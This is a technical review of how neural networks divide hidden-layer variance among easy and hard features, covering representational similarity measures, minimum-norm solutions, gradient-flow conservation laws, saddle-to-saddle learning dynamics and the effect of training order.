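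These results are a reason not to infer a feature's importance from its variance. Lampinen and colleagues don't rely on that inference, because they made the features equally important by design and then measured how much variance each one explained. A more serious problem is that one can change the shares of variance without changing what the network computes. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, the features had variances of 9 and 1. If one replaces the weaker unit with nine copies and divides its output weight among them, the output stays the same, but each feature now explains 50% of the variance.

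The same problem affects common methods for comparing networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart a network's activity patterns are for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances between two networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), copying units, for example, alters the results of both methods even though it is irrelevant to the task.

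RSA can also make two solutions to the same task look like opposites. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) compares two ways to compute XOR with two units. In one, the units compute AND and OR. In the other, each unit detects one of the two patterns in which the bits differ. XOR explains a third of the variance in both solutions, but the distances between the inputs' representations in one have a correlation of −0.8 with those in the other.

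Switching between such methods changes little in practice. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results from RSA when they replaced ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two activity patterns. The similar results offer limited reassurance, because a feature that changes the activity a lot also changes its direction a lot.

Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activity correlates best, and it counts low-variance directions as much as high-variance ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) shows that linear CKA resembles this analysis but weights each direction by the variance it explains. Choosing between the two therefore depends largely on whether directions that explain more variance should count more.

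No measure is neutral here. Dropping the weights has a drawback, as Lampinen and colleagues argue in the follow-up. The basic network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its 64-unit penultimate layer can affect its answers. A measure that treats all directions alike would mostly reflect the other 62, which are irrelevant to behaviour.

### Shifting the activity

The intervention described earlier shows that the directions the regression finds affect the network's answers, which we would not expect if the shares were a mere artefact of the regression. A shift along either feature's direction could flip every answer on that feature without changing answers on the other. The network therefore uses the parity signal, which has a 5% share.

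The gap also matters in practice. Because the parity needed a smaller shift, random disturbances of the layer would probably corrupt it before the other feature. A decoder's perfect accuracy on both features would not reveal this difference.

Lampinen and colleagues ran this test on only one kind of network. It shows that the direction they found is enough to change the network's answers, but the network may also use other directions, since a strong push in one can override a weaker contribution from another. Parity, for example, could still have a second code in the unexplained variance. The artefact objection therefore fails for the signals that the regression found, but their shares may not capture everything the network devotes to each feature.

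### Whether "bias" is the right word

Part of the dispute over the word "bias" is about what it means for two features to play the same role. Lampinen and colleagues call the roles equal because the network has one output for each feature. They grant that one could reasonably count the difficulty of computing a feature as part of its role, in which case the single bit and the parity would not have equal roles. They regard their usage as a convention and don't think a different convention would change the results.

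In the XOR example, the share of one third follows from the code and requires no preference in training, so it would be odd to call it a bias of the network. A researcher makes an error only by concluding from the low share that XOR is less important to the network's computation than a linear feature is.

Lampinen and colleagues defend this sense of "bias" in the follow-up, and they give a good example of such an error. They used RSA to compare networks trained on several hard features with each other and with networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs. The hard-feature networks resembled the easy-feature networks more than they resembled one another, although the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks. Neuroscientists often use the similarity between individuals as a ceiling for how well a model could match a brain. By that standard, the easy-feature networks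 would have passed as excellent models of the hard-feature networks.

Uneven activity can make comparisons misleading in this way regardless of its cause. The conjecture about implicit inductive bias also requires a preference in training, and the best candidate for the effect of that preference is the large gap that remains after counting all the hard feature's input patterns.

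## Which representation gradient descent ends in

If the gap that remains after counting input patterns reflects a bias in training, that bias may affect which of the many possible solutions training reaches. For linear networks, one can calculate that solution exactly.

### Many hidden codes for one function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

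h = W₁x  and  ŷ = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, h the hidden activity and ŷ the output. W₁ holds the input weights and W₂ the readout weights. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, one can therefore make the replacement

W₁ → QW₁  and  W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

This turns the hidden activity h into Qh, and the new readout undoes the change exactly. The pairs (2, ½) and (½, 2) from the two-weight network are the case where Q is a single number.

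Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity for 16 items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories. They did much the same with 1,024 rectified units trained on handwritten digits, though there they preserved only the predicted class of each training image, not the exact outputs.

Some choices of Q do not change the variance shares. Rotating the hidden activity changes what each unit does but preserves all lengths and angles, and R² depends only on those. The representational similarity matrix records these lengths and angles as a table of dot products between the hidden patterns for each pair of inputs. If H lists the hidden patterns as columns, the table is HᵀH, and Q changes it to HᵀQᵀQH. Only rotations and reflections, for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, are guaranteed to leave it unchanged.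 Because the variance shares depend only on this table, data that determine the table also determine the shares.

### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four overlapping classes. The general linear solutions are all the weight settings with the lowest possible training error. Least-squares solutions also give the product W₂W₁ the smallest possible sum of squares, so the output ignores input directions that never occurred in training. Minimum representation-norm solutions have the smallest value of

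‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X lists the training inputs as columns and the double bars again denote a sum of squares. This adds up the squared hidden activity and the squared readout weights. Minimum weight-norm solutions have the smallest value of ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖².

Neither the training error nor the size of W₂W₁ determines the hidden code, because Q cancels out of the product. In the first two classes, the hidden layer can even encode irrelevant parts of the input, as long as the readout cancels them. Minimizing the two norms removes all of this freedom except rotations and reflections of the hidden patterns. Stretching a hidden direction raises one norm and lowers the other, so each direction has a single scale that minimizes the total, and encoding irrelevant inputs only increases that total.

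Suppose the network has to copy two independent bits to its output. One is on in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%, so their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. We subtract each bit's average to keep constants out of the calculation. The product W₂W₁ must then be the identity matrix.

In the minimum weight-norm solution, each bit enters and leaves the hidden layer with a total weight of 1. The sum of squared weights is 4, and the hidden variances are still 0.25 for the common bit and 0.09 for the rare one, which are shares of 74% and 26%. Multiplying the rare bit's hidden direction by 10 and its readout by 1/10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but raises the rare bit's hidden variance to 9. The shares become 3% for the common bit and 97% for the rare one, and the sum of squared weights rises to about 102.

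The minimum representation-norm solution gives a third result. If a bit has variance v and its hidden direction has length a, the solution minimizes the sum of an activity term proportional to a²v and a readout term proportional to 1/a². Their sum is smallest when a² is proportional to 1/√v, which makes the hidden variance proportional to √v, so the shares are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3.

| Class of solution | What it minimizes besides the error | Shares of the common and the rare bit |
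|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Any split |
| Least-squares | The product W₂W₁ | Any split |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and readout weights | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights | 74% and 26% |

The two norm-minimizing classes coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

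Braun and colleagues asked what a network gains from a representation that the data determine. Robustness to noisy inputs turned out not to require one. Random noise of variance σ² on every input raises the expected loss by

½ σ² ‖W₂W₁‖²

This depends only on the product, so it is the same for all hidden codes that produce the same function. Low error on new data doesn't constrain the hidden code either.

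Noise in the weights is different, because the hidden activity multiplies any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the input weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solutions, so only those solutions are as robust as possible. In the two-bit example, the stretched code has 27 times the hidden variance of the unstretched one, so the same noise in the readout weights increases the expected loss by 27 times as much. Its smaller readout weights only halve the increase caused by noise in the input weights.

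Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. They rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units with no outgoing weights, none of which changed the output. When they then added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Duplication raised the error less than the other changes because the noise partly averaged out.

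Robustness is a benefit of these representations, but it does not explain how ordinary training, which adds no weight noise, would find them. The analysis by Braun and colleagues makes no assumption about the learning algorithm.

### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. By the chain rule, the two sets of weights change at the rates

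dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG  and  dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

The product rule then gives the same rate of change for W₁W₁ᵀ as for W₂ᵀW₂, namely

−(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂)

Their difference therefore never changes:

C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for any differentiable loss and any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them.

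If all the weights start very close to zero, C is nearly zero and stays so. At the end of training, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ are then practically equal. In the two-bit example W₂W₁ is also the identity matrix I, and so

(W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = (W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁) = I

Since W₁ᵀW₁ has no negative eigenvalues, it must itself be the identity. The hidden patterns then have the same dot products as the inputs, and the shares are 74% and 26%. Gradient flow from a tiny initialization therefore ends in the minimum weight-norm solution, provided that it fits the data. From weights of exactly zero, it would never move. In the stretched solution, C has an entry of 100 − 0.01 = 99.99, so gradient flow could reach it only from an initialization with the same imbalance.

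Real training takes finite steps, and these reduce the imbalance. For two weights a and b that enter the loss only through their product, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, show that each step changes the difference of squares by a simple factor:

a² − b² → (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

Here η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab. The loss is flattest where a and b are equal, so this fits the run described by Chemnitz and colleagues, which ended on a flatter part of the curve ab = 1. Noisy gradients can keep shrinking the imbalance towards zero, but once the network fits every example exactly, g is zero for each example and the imbalance stops shrinking.

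### What the linear case explains

The minimum weight-norm solution explains a gap between common and rare features. The earlier calculation of this gap was based on both features moving the activity by the same distance, and the two-bit network gives a reason to assume this.

The solution doesn't explain a gap between an easy and a hard feature that are equally common. A linear network can't compute a parity, but the parity's value can be supplied as an extra input bit. The parity then has a variance of 0.25, the same as a single bit, and both get 50%. Any effect of difficulty must therefore come from computing the feature, which this network doesn't do.

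Training order also doesn't affect which representation a linear network ends in. Suppose a network learns the common bit first and the rare bit is added to the task later. This changes the loss, but C is conserved for any loss that depends only on the product, so C stays nearly zero throughout. The network ends with shares of 74% and 26%, as it would if it had learned the rare bit first. In the perceptrons of Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, learning the hard feature first changed the outcome.

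A nonlinear network has more room for such a trace. For rectified units, Du and colleagues prove only that each unit conserves the difference between its squared incoming weights and its squared outgoing weights. A layer of 64 units therefore has 64 conserved numbers, whereas C has 2,080 independent entries. The 64 numbers relate the size of each unit's incoming weights to the size of its outgoing weights, but they don't determine which features the unit responds to.

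### Margins and the code for a parity

In classification with the usual logistic loss, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. The weights keep growing, so what matters is the direction in which they grow. Theorists mostly study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a factor z multiplies the output by a fixed power of z. Rectified networks without added constants are an example. With labels yᵢ of −1 or +1, the margin of such a network f is

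γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖)

Maximizing the normalized margin means finding the weights with the smallest norm for which yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) is at least 1 on every example, so it is the classification counterpart of minimizing the weight norm in regression.

Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that gradient descent on homogeneous networks moves towards a stationary point of this margin problem, as Gronich and Vardi recount in *Watch Your Step* (2026). Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of the weights converges for a broad class of such networks, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). However, a stationary point need not have the largest margin, because it can be a local optimum or not an optimum at all.

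For some tasks, maximizing the margin almost completely determines the hidden representation. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) analysed networks with one hidden layer, whose units raise their weighted sum to the k-th power, trained on the parity of k of the input bits. They measured the size of the weights with a norm adapted to these units. In every solution with the largest margin, each active unit has weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero weight on the others. They also trained such a network on the parity of four bits out of ten, with a penalty on the same norm. Its margin approached the predicted value, and its weights had the predicted form.

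Under this result, when the input is four bits of ±1, each hidden unit's activity is proportional to s⁴, where s is a sum of the bits with some signs flipped. The value of s⁴ is 256 for two of the 16 patterns, 16 for eight, and 0 for the other six. The parity explains only 3/35 of the variance of such a unit, or about 9%, which is close to the 7% for a code with one unit per pattern. Margin maximization can therefore lead a network to use a code in which a parity explains little of the variance, and to that extent even the coding effect may reflect an implicit bias.

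This setting has no easy feature to compare with the parity. Fourth-power units can't compute even a single input bit, because they give the same output for an input and its negation.

### An easy and a hard feature at minimum norm

A network with one hidden layer of rectified units and no bias terms can output both the value of one bit and the XOR of two others, all coded as ±1. One can calculate the smallest sum of squared weights that gives exact outputs on all eight inputs. To reach this minimum, the network uses two units for the single bit and one for each of the four XOR patterns, or copies of these units, and no unit mixes the two features.

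The single bit, the easy feature, explains 32% of this layer's variance. The value of XOR, the hard feature, explains 23%, but all four XOR patterns together explain 68%. XOR needs more total weight (a sum of squares of 5.7, against 4 for the single bit). The minimum-norm solution divides each unit's weight equally between its incoming and outgoing connections, so XOR also gets more incoming weight and therefore more activity. In the perceptrons, the easy feature usually explained more variance even when all patterns were counted, so a minimum norm of this kind does not explain the gap that remained there.

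A deeper network could behave differently. Suppose that the last hidden layer holds only the finished value of each feature, and that a separate part of the network with m layers of weights computes each one. Multiplying those weights by s multiplies the signal by sᵐ and the sum of squares by s². If a signal of size 1 costs K, a signal of size a costs K a^(2/m), and reading it out costs 1/a². The total cost is lowest when

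a² = (m/K)^(m/(m+1))

A feature that costs more to compute then gets a weaker signal and a stronger readout, as Lampinen and colleagues found for the parity. In their basic perceptron, where m is 4, the parity would have to cost about 18 times as much as the single bit to end up with a tenth of the single bit's variance. For a fixed ratio of costs, the gap in variance grows with m, and deeper perceptrons did show larger gaps.

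This is the most direct way to get from a known implicit bias to the measured gap, but the calculation is rough. It ignores added constants and units that serve both features, and it doesn't show that a four-bit parity is anywhere near 18 times as demanding.

### Whether training reaches the minimum norm

The argument also requires gradient descent to end near the minimum norm in nonlinear networks, and the theory supports this only in special cases. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied regression with one or two rectified units. With n random examples and d input dimensions of equal variance, the trained weights are close to the minimum-norm weights but not equal to them, differing by a distance of order √(n/d). The proof requires d to be at least of order n², and the basic perceptron experiment is far outside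 this range, with 4,096 examples of 32 bits each. Lai and colleagues also cite an earlier counterexample by Vardi and Shamir, in which no rule like minimum norm describes the result of training even a single rectified unit.

There is also evidence that training doesn't always find the same minimum-norm representation. The small XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues fell into six types depending on their random starting weights, and the perceptrons' shares depended on training order.

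The optimizer also affects which solution training reaches. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam with a constant learning rate has no fixed margin bias in linear networks with more than two layers and one unit per hidden layer. On the same data, the final direction of the weights varies continuously with the initialization. They extend the result to wider linear networks for all convex measures of weight size, including the sum of squares.

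To measure the preference directly, Rudoler and colleagues estimate an implicit penalty by looking for a function of the weights whose gradient cancels the gradient of the loss at the end of training. But in a network that fits its data perfectly, the gradient of the loss is zero, so there is nothing to cancel. The method would therefore miss a preference for small weights that comes only from small initial weights.

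### Collapse under weight decay

Weight decay, an explicit penalty on the weights, allows a much more precise prediction. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained perceptrons and residual networks on six regression datasets covering simulated robots, driving and the age of faces. With weight decay, activity in the penultimate layer collapsed onto as many directions as there were outputs. If the targets are uncorrelated, the readout weights for different targets also become perpendicular, and their sizes depend on each target's standard deviation.

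To explain this, Andriopoulos and colleagues treat the penultimate activity as free variables that training optimizes directly, with a penalty on their size. When the penalties are very small, the hidden variances are proportional to the square roots of the target variances. The two-bit example again gives 62.5% and 37.5%, because the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the same quantity.

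Of the results for nonlinear networks here, this one gives the clearest prediction about hidden shares, but the prediction does not fit the perceptron. It says that a single bit and a parity that are equally common should each explain 50% of the variance, whereas the measured shares differ about tenfold and leave part of the variance unexplained. The model does not account for differences in difficulty, because it lets training choose the hidden activity freely, which makes every feature equally easy to represent. It also predicts no collapse without weight decay, which Andriopoulos and colleagues confirmed in experiments. The perceptron's layer had clearly not collapsed, because its two strongest directions both followed the easy feature.

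### Low rank

Other results concern how many directions a network uses. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) consider data in which one input coordinate predicts the label linearly and others predict it only nonlinearly. They prove that, if training converges and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network relies on the linear coordinate alone. The nonlinear features get no share of the hidden activity, but the network doesn't compute them either, so this is a simplicity bias in which function the network learns. The result doesn't show how a network would divide its activity if it had to output both kinds of feature.

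Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the requirement of a linear predictor, but again with only one label to predict. They show that when the weights start very small, the units that come to matter cluster around a few directions, however many units the layer has. For XOR-like data, they identify these directions and find that the simplicity bias grows stronger late in training.

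A preference for few directions can't by itself determine which feature gets the most variance. A common measure of how many directions a layer effectively uses is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of direction i. For the two-bit example it gives 1.8 when the shares are 74% and 26%, and 1.1 when they are 3% and 97%. The second code has the lower effective rank, yet it favours the rare bit.

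Morwani and Batra's team also found simplicity bias without low-rank weights. They trained small networks to classify birds from the features of an image model. When training changed the first-layer weights substantially, the effective rank of those weights fell sharply. Only three input directions determined the answers, and replacing the rest of the input with the corresponding part of another picture's input lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 91.5%. When a larger initialization kept the weights close to their starting values, the rank stayed high throughout training, but the answers still depended on only six directions. The same replacement lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 89.7%. Networks with very different hidden weights can therefore show much the same simplicity bias in their outputs.

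## Whether features learned first keep a larger share

In Lampinen and colleagues' perceptrons, the features' final shares of hidden-layer activity differed depending on which feature was learned first, so explaining the final solution requires knowing how training reached it. Perhaps an early feature keeps some of the activity it gained while the hidden layer represented little else. But a common cause could also explain both the early learning and the larger share. Knowing why some features are learned first would help distinguish these explanations.

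### Why gradient descent learns one feature at a time

Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, and follow a single feature through it. The input x enters the hidden layer through a weight a and leaves it through a weight b, so the output is abx. Training minimizes ½E(y − abx)², where y is the target. Let c = E[xy] be the covariance of input and target, and v = E[x²] the variance of the input, with both averages set to zero. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rates

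da/dt = b(c − abv)  and  db/dt = a(c − abv)

The strength of the feature is s = ab. By the product rule,

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(c − vs)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(c − vs)

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives the equations for any number of hidden units. Uncorrelated features with separate hidden directions each follow the simple equation independently.

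While s is small, the term vs hardly matters and s grows exponentially at the rate 2c. It then levels off at c/v. From a starting strength s₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = ln(c/(vs₀) − 1) / 2c

If the logarithm stays fixed, doubling c halves this time. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived this inverse relation for linear networks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies networks that learn many parities. It builds on the same S-shaped growth and reports that nonlinear networks follow similar curves.

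In the earlier task of copying two bits, the target is the input itself, so c equals v, which is 0.25 for the common bit and 0.09 for the rare one. If both start at s = 0.001, the common bit reaches half strength after 13.8 time units and the rare one after 38.4. When the common bit is at half strength, the rare one has reached only 0.012, because exponential growth turns a threefold difference in rate into a fortyfold difference in strength.

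The loss falls in two steps. It drops from about 0.17 to about 0.04 as the network learns the common bit, stays nearly flat for a while, and then drops to zero. It stays flat because the rare bit's two weights are still tiny, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other. If both weights were exactly zero, their gradients would also be zero and training would stop at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but moving in some directions would still reduce the loss.

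### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

In saddle-to-saddle learning, training slows near one saddle point after another. Zhang and colleagues explain this behavior for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Their explanation starts from the fact that the best solution of a narrow network is also a stationary point of a wider one. For example, an extra ReLU unit with zero incoming and outgoing weights adds nothing to the output and receives no gradient.

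A wide network can also behave like a narrow one during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. If a network leaves a saddle along a path where units stay identical in this way, it behaves as if it had gained a single unit, and it moves toward the best solution available at that width. A solution is "simpler" in this sense if it needs fewer units, which for a network of rectified units corresponds to fewer kinks in its function.

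The theory is less general about why training would follow these paths. In two-layer linear networks, it does so because some directions in the data grow much faster than others, as in the two-bit example. In two-layer networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, the differences in speed come from the units' random starting weights. A plateau therefore doesn't prove that the features learned before and after it differ in strength.

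Deep rectified networks are harder to analyse. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that along the fastest way out of the saddle at zero, the activity in the deeper layers varies almost entirely along one direction. They only conjecture that a sequence of further saddles follows. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has shown that deeper networks learn from saddle to saddle throughout training.

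Ordinary image classifiers do learn in a recognizable order, however. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited pictures so that each pixel's range of values matched another class, while the original object stayed recognizable. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the edited pictures to that other class, most often at around step 512. Later in training they relied more on complex statistics, and the feature they had learned first lost much of its influence on their answers. A feature learned first may therefore not stay important. But these features were alternative ways to predict one label, whereas the perceptron had to output both of its features until the end of training.

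### The weak early signal of a parity

A single input bit has a strong covariance with its target. A parity has none. With bits coded as ±1, the parity of four bits is y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, and its covariance with x₁ is

E[x₁y] = E[x₂x₃x₄] = 0

because x₁² is always 1 and the other three bits are independent. The same holds for every other input. In the linear equation c is therefore zero, and the strength never grows.

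A rectified unit can do better, but not by much. At the start of training, when the outputs are close to zero, the gradient on its weight from bit i is proportional to

E[xᵢ g(x) y]

where g(x) is 1 if the unit is on for input x and 0 if it is off. If the target is the single bit x₁, the gradient on that bit's weight is E[g(x)], the fraction of inputs that turn the unit on, or about a half. If the target is the parity, the gradient on the same weight is E[x₂x₃x₄ g(x)]. This differs from zero only if the unit's switching happens to depend on the parity of the other three bits.

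For a unit with equal weights on 33 input bits (an odd number avoids ties), an exact calculation gives this quantity a magnitude of about 0.0023, over 200 times smaller than the single bit's 0.5. In a sample of 4,096 examples, the size of the perceptron's training set, chance alone produces values of about 0.011, roughly five times the parity's signal in this unit. Units with uneven random weights can have a stronger signal, and the network can combine many units, but the parity's signal still starts out much weaker than the single bit's.

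Several theories describe this handicap in general terms. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) shows that, for smooth deep networks with small initial weights and one output, the length of the first plateau is inversely proportional to the size of E[yx]. Experiments on two standard image datasets confirmed the relation. The theory doesn't cover parities, because they make E[yx] zero. If the network escapes the plateau at all, weaker, higher-order effects must drive the escape, on a different timescale.

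*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* conjectures that learning time grows as a power of the number of inputs, d. The exponent is the larger of 2 and the target's "leap", which is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover together. A single bit would take a time of order d², and a four-bit parity a time of order d⁴. With 32 inputs, the parity would take about 1,000 times as long, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

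The parity can be easy to represent even though it is hard to find. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) note in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that a two-layer network can represent the parity of k known bits with a number of units proportional to k, however many other inputs there are. But to find those bits among D inputs from noisy gradients, a network with non-negative initial weights needs the number of sufficiently different directions in its hidden activity, multiplied by the number of fresh examples, to be of order D^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. For four bits out of 32, that product is about 33,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A layer with more varied units can therefore detect the parity from less data. The extra variety is unnecessary once the relevant bits have been found, so the difficulty of finding a feature doesn't by itself determine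 its final share.

Linear features are not always learned first, either. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained rectified networks on four examples whose label was both the XOR of two ±1 inputs and the sign of a third input with values ±Δ. A group of units that follows the third input receives a signal of size Δ/2, while a unit that fires for just one example receives √(2 + Δ²)/4. These are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value the networks adopted the XOR solution, although a linear one would still have worked. XOR can be learned first here because there are no noise bits to hide it, so a unit can easily respond to a single pattern. The order depends on signal strength, and the linear feature has a much stronger signal in the perceptron task.

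### Early learning and a large share as effects of one cause

In a linear network that starts with balanced layers, a feature's hidden variance is sv throughout training. The common bit starts with 74% of the variance. When it reaches half strength, its share is 99%, because the rare bit has barely begun to grow. By the end of training, the common bit's share is back to 74%.

Being learned first thus has a large effect on the shares for a while but none in the end. The common bit is learned first and also has the larger final share, but its higher variance causes both. Anyone who compared only the learning curves with the final shares would find a perfect association and might wrongly conclude that the common bit had kept its early advantage.

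This is a problem for Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that common features have larger shares because the network learns them earlier. The suggestion may be right for nonlinear networks, but changing a feature's frequency can't test it, since that changes both the learning order and the variance. Any attempt to even out the shares with extra data would have the same problem. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the examples that a model learns late, and found that a simplified attention model then learned its features at more even speeds. They measured learning times and accuracy, not shares. Even if the shares had become more equal, the new frequencies could have been the direct cause.

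With an easy and a hard feature, too, the order of learning and the difference in share could have a common cause. The parity's nonlinearity deprives it of an early gradient, which explains why the network learns it late. The nonlinearity also forces the network to use intermediate quantities and more weight, which could reduce the parity's share no matter when the network learned it. But an experimenter can reverse the order in which the network learns the two features without changing the data, which isn't possible with frequency.

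### Training the hard feature first

Lampinen and colleagues trained perceptrons on one feature until they had learned it, and only then added the other. When the easy feature came first, the final shares of the variance were about the same as with simultaneous training, in which the network learns the easy feature first anyway. When the hard feature came first, it initially explained more variance, but the easy feature soon overtook it once training on the easy feature began. The easy feature still dominated at the end, though by a somewhat smaller margin than usual.

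Suppose the two-bit linear network goes through the same procedure, with the rare bit fully learned and the common bit starting at 0.001. The rare bit then has nearly all the hidden variance. The common bit overtakes it after 12.7 time units, when the common bit's strength passes 0.36, and the shares end, as always, at 74% for the common bit and 26% for the rare bit. Overtaking is therefore what one would see in a network where learning order has no lasting effect on the shares.

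The linear network can't reproduce the narrower gap at the end. If order had no lasting effect, the gap should have returned to its usual size, and if order were the only cause, the hard feature should have come out ahead. The perceptrons ended between these two outcomes, which is good evidence both that order has some effect on the shares and that something else favours the easy feature. Counting all the hard feature's input patterns makes the effect of order much clearer, as the earlier comparison showed.

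Even when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, a decoder for it concentrated on fewer units than a decoder for the easy feature. Learning order therefore can't be the main reason for the hard feature's sparser code.

Pretraining on the hard feature does not fully reverse the order of the two features, however. In the untrained perceptron, the easy bit already explains more variance than the parity does, so it is difficult to make the hard feature the first one represented, even if it is learned first. Pretraining also gives the hard feature extra training time, and weights keep growing under a logistic loss, so some of the hard feature's gain may come from longer training rather than from being learned first.

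The identity behind layer balance suggests where a nonlinear network could store a trace of the order. Rawal and DeWeese derive how fast the balance between two layers drifts under any smooth activation function. The drift is zero in a linear network, and negligible while the hidden activity is very small. Their formula for a pair of units contains the term

σ′(u)w − σ(w)

where u and w are the weighted sums that the two units receive, σ is the activation function and σ′ is its slope. For rectified units, this is zero when both are on or both are off, but not when only one of them is on. Units that respond to different inputs can therefore break the conservation law that erases the order in a linear network. Pretraining on a parity has to create units of this kind. The formula doesn't say which feature gains from the drift, so it only explains how a lasting effect is possible.

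Transformers retained weaker traces of the order in which they learned features. Lampinen and colleagues trained them on the letter task with its eight features, adding one feature at a time and phasing in each new one over 100 passes through the data. Earlier features tended to have larger shares, more clearly in the encoder than in the decoder. The encoder's ranking of the features barely changed after the first few features were added. They suggest that its representations may by then have been good enough for the remaining features, so there was little left to learn that would change the ranking.

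In the decoder, each new feature disrupted the ones before it, and the disruption grew as the number of features increased. The older features recovered, but their shares tended to fall towards the end of each stage, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to weight decay. Weight decay could explain part of the difference from the perceptrons, since it keeps shrinking weights that are no longer needed to produce the outputs, including those left over from earlier training. The architecture, the optimizer and the number of features also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

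Nor is an early start always enough. Residual networks learn colour first, yet they can end up representing shape more strongly.

### Smaller initial weights

Theories of sequential learning apply best when the initial weights are very small. Zhang and colleagues show this for the linear case. Let ε be the size of the initial weights, and let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of a stronger and a weaker feature. When the stronger feature's weights have reached full size, the weaker one's are still of order

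ε^(1 − c₂/c₁)

As ε shrinks, this quantity also shrinks, and the stages separate more cleanly. In the two-bit example, lowering the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.000001 increases the interval between the two learning times from about 25 to 49 time units. With large initial weights, by contrast, a wide network can fit the data while its weights barely change, and the stages disappear.

Depth strengthens the effect. In a two-layer network, halving the initial weights adds a fixed amount of time to the first plateau. The basic perceptron has five layers of weights. If all five start small, Rawal and DeWeese's result implies that halving the initial weights makes the plateau eight times as long.

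If a feature keeps part of what it gains before other features are learned, smaller initial weights should widen the gap between easy and hard features. Lampinen and colleagues found that smaller weights did give the easy feature a somewhat larger advantage. Their main experiments used initial weights of a standard size, which roughly preserves the variance of signals from layer to layer.

The result fits the learning-order explanation, but it also fits others. In the linear network, a longer delay between learning the two bits does not change their final shares, so the learning-order explanation depends on the nonlinear trace that the pretraining experiment points to. Smaller initial weights also bring linear networks closer to the minimum weight-norm solution, and in a deep network that solution may give a weaker signal to a feature that needs larger weights. A simpler possibility is that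 some of the random activity that large initial weights create in the hidden layer remains after training, which would lower both features' shares and make the gap between them look smaller. Measuring absolute variances as well as shares would help check this.

### The late rise of the easy feature

The easy feature's variance rises again long after the network has learned it, and neither an early start nor a common cause explains this. In the linear equation, s stops changing once it reaches c/v, regardless of other features. If the easy feature only kept its early gains, its variance would stay level.

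The perceptrons' outputs keep growing under the logistic loss, but more slowly as the answers become more confident, because well-classified examples contribute less and less to the gradient. This growth would not speed up when the network begins to master the parity, which is when Lampinen and colleagues saw the steepest rise.

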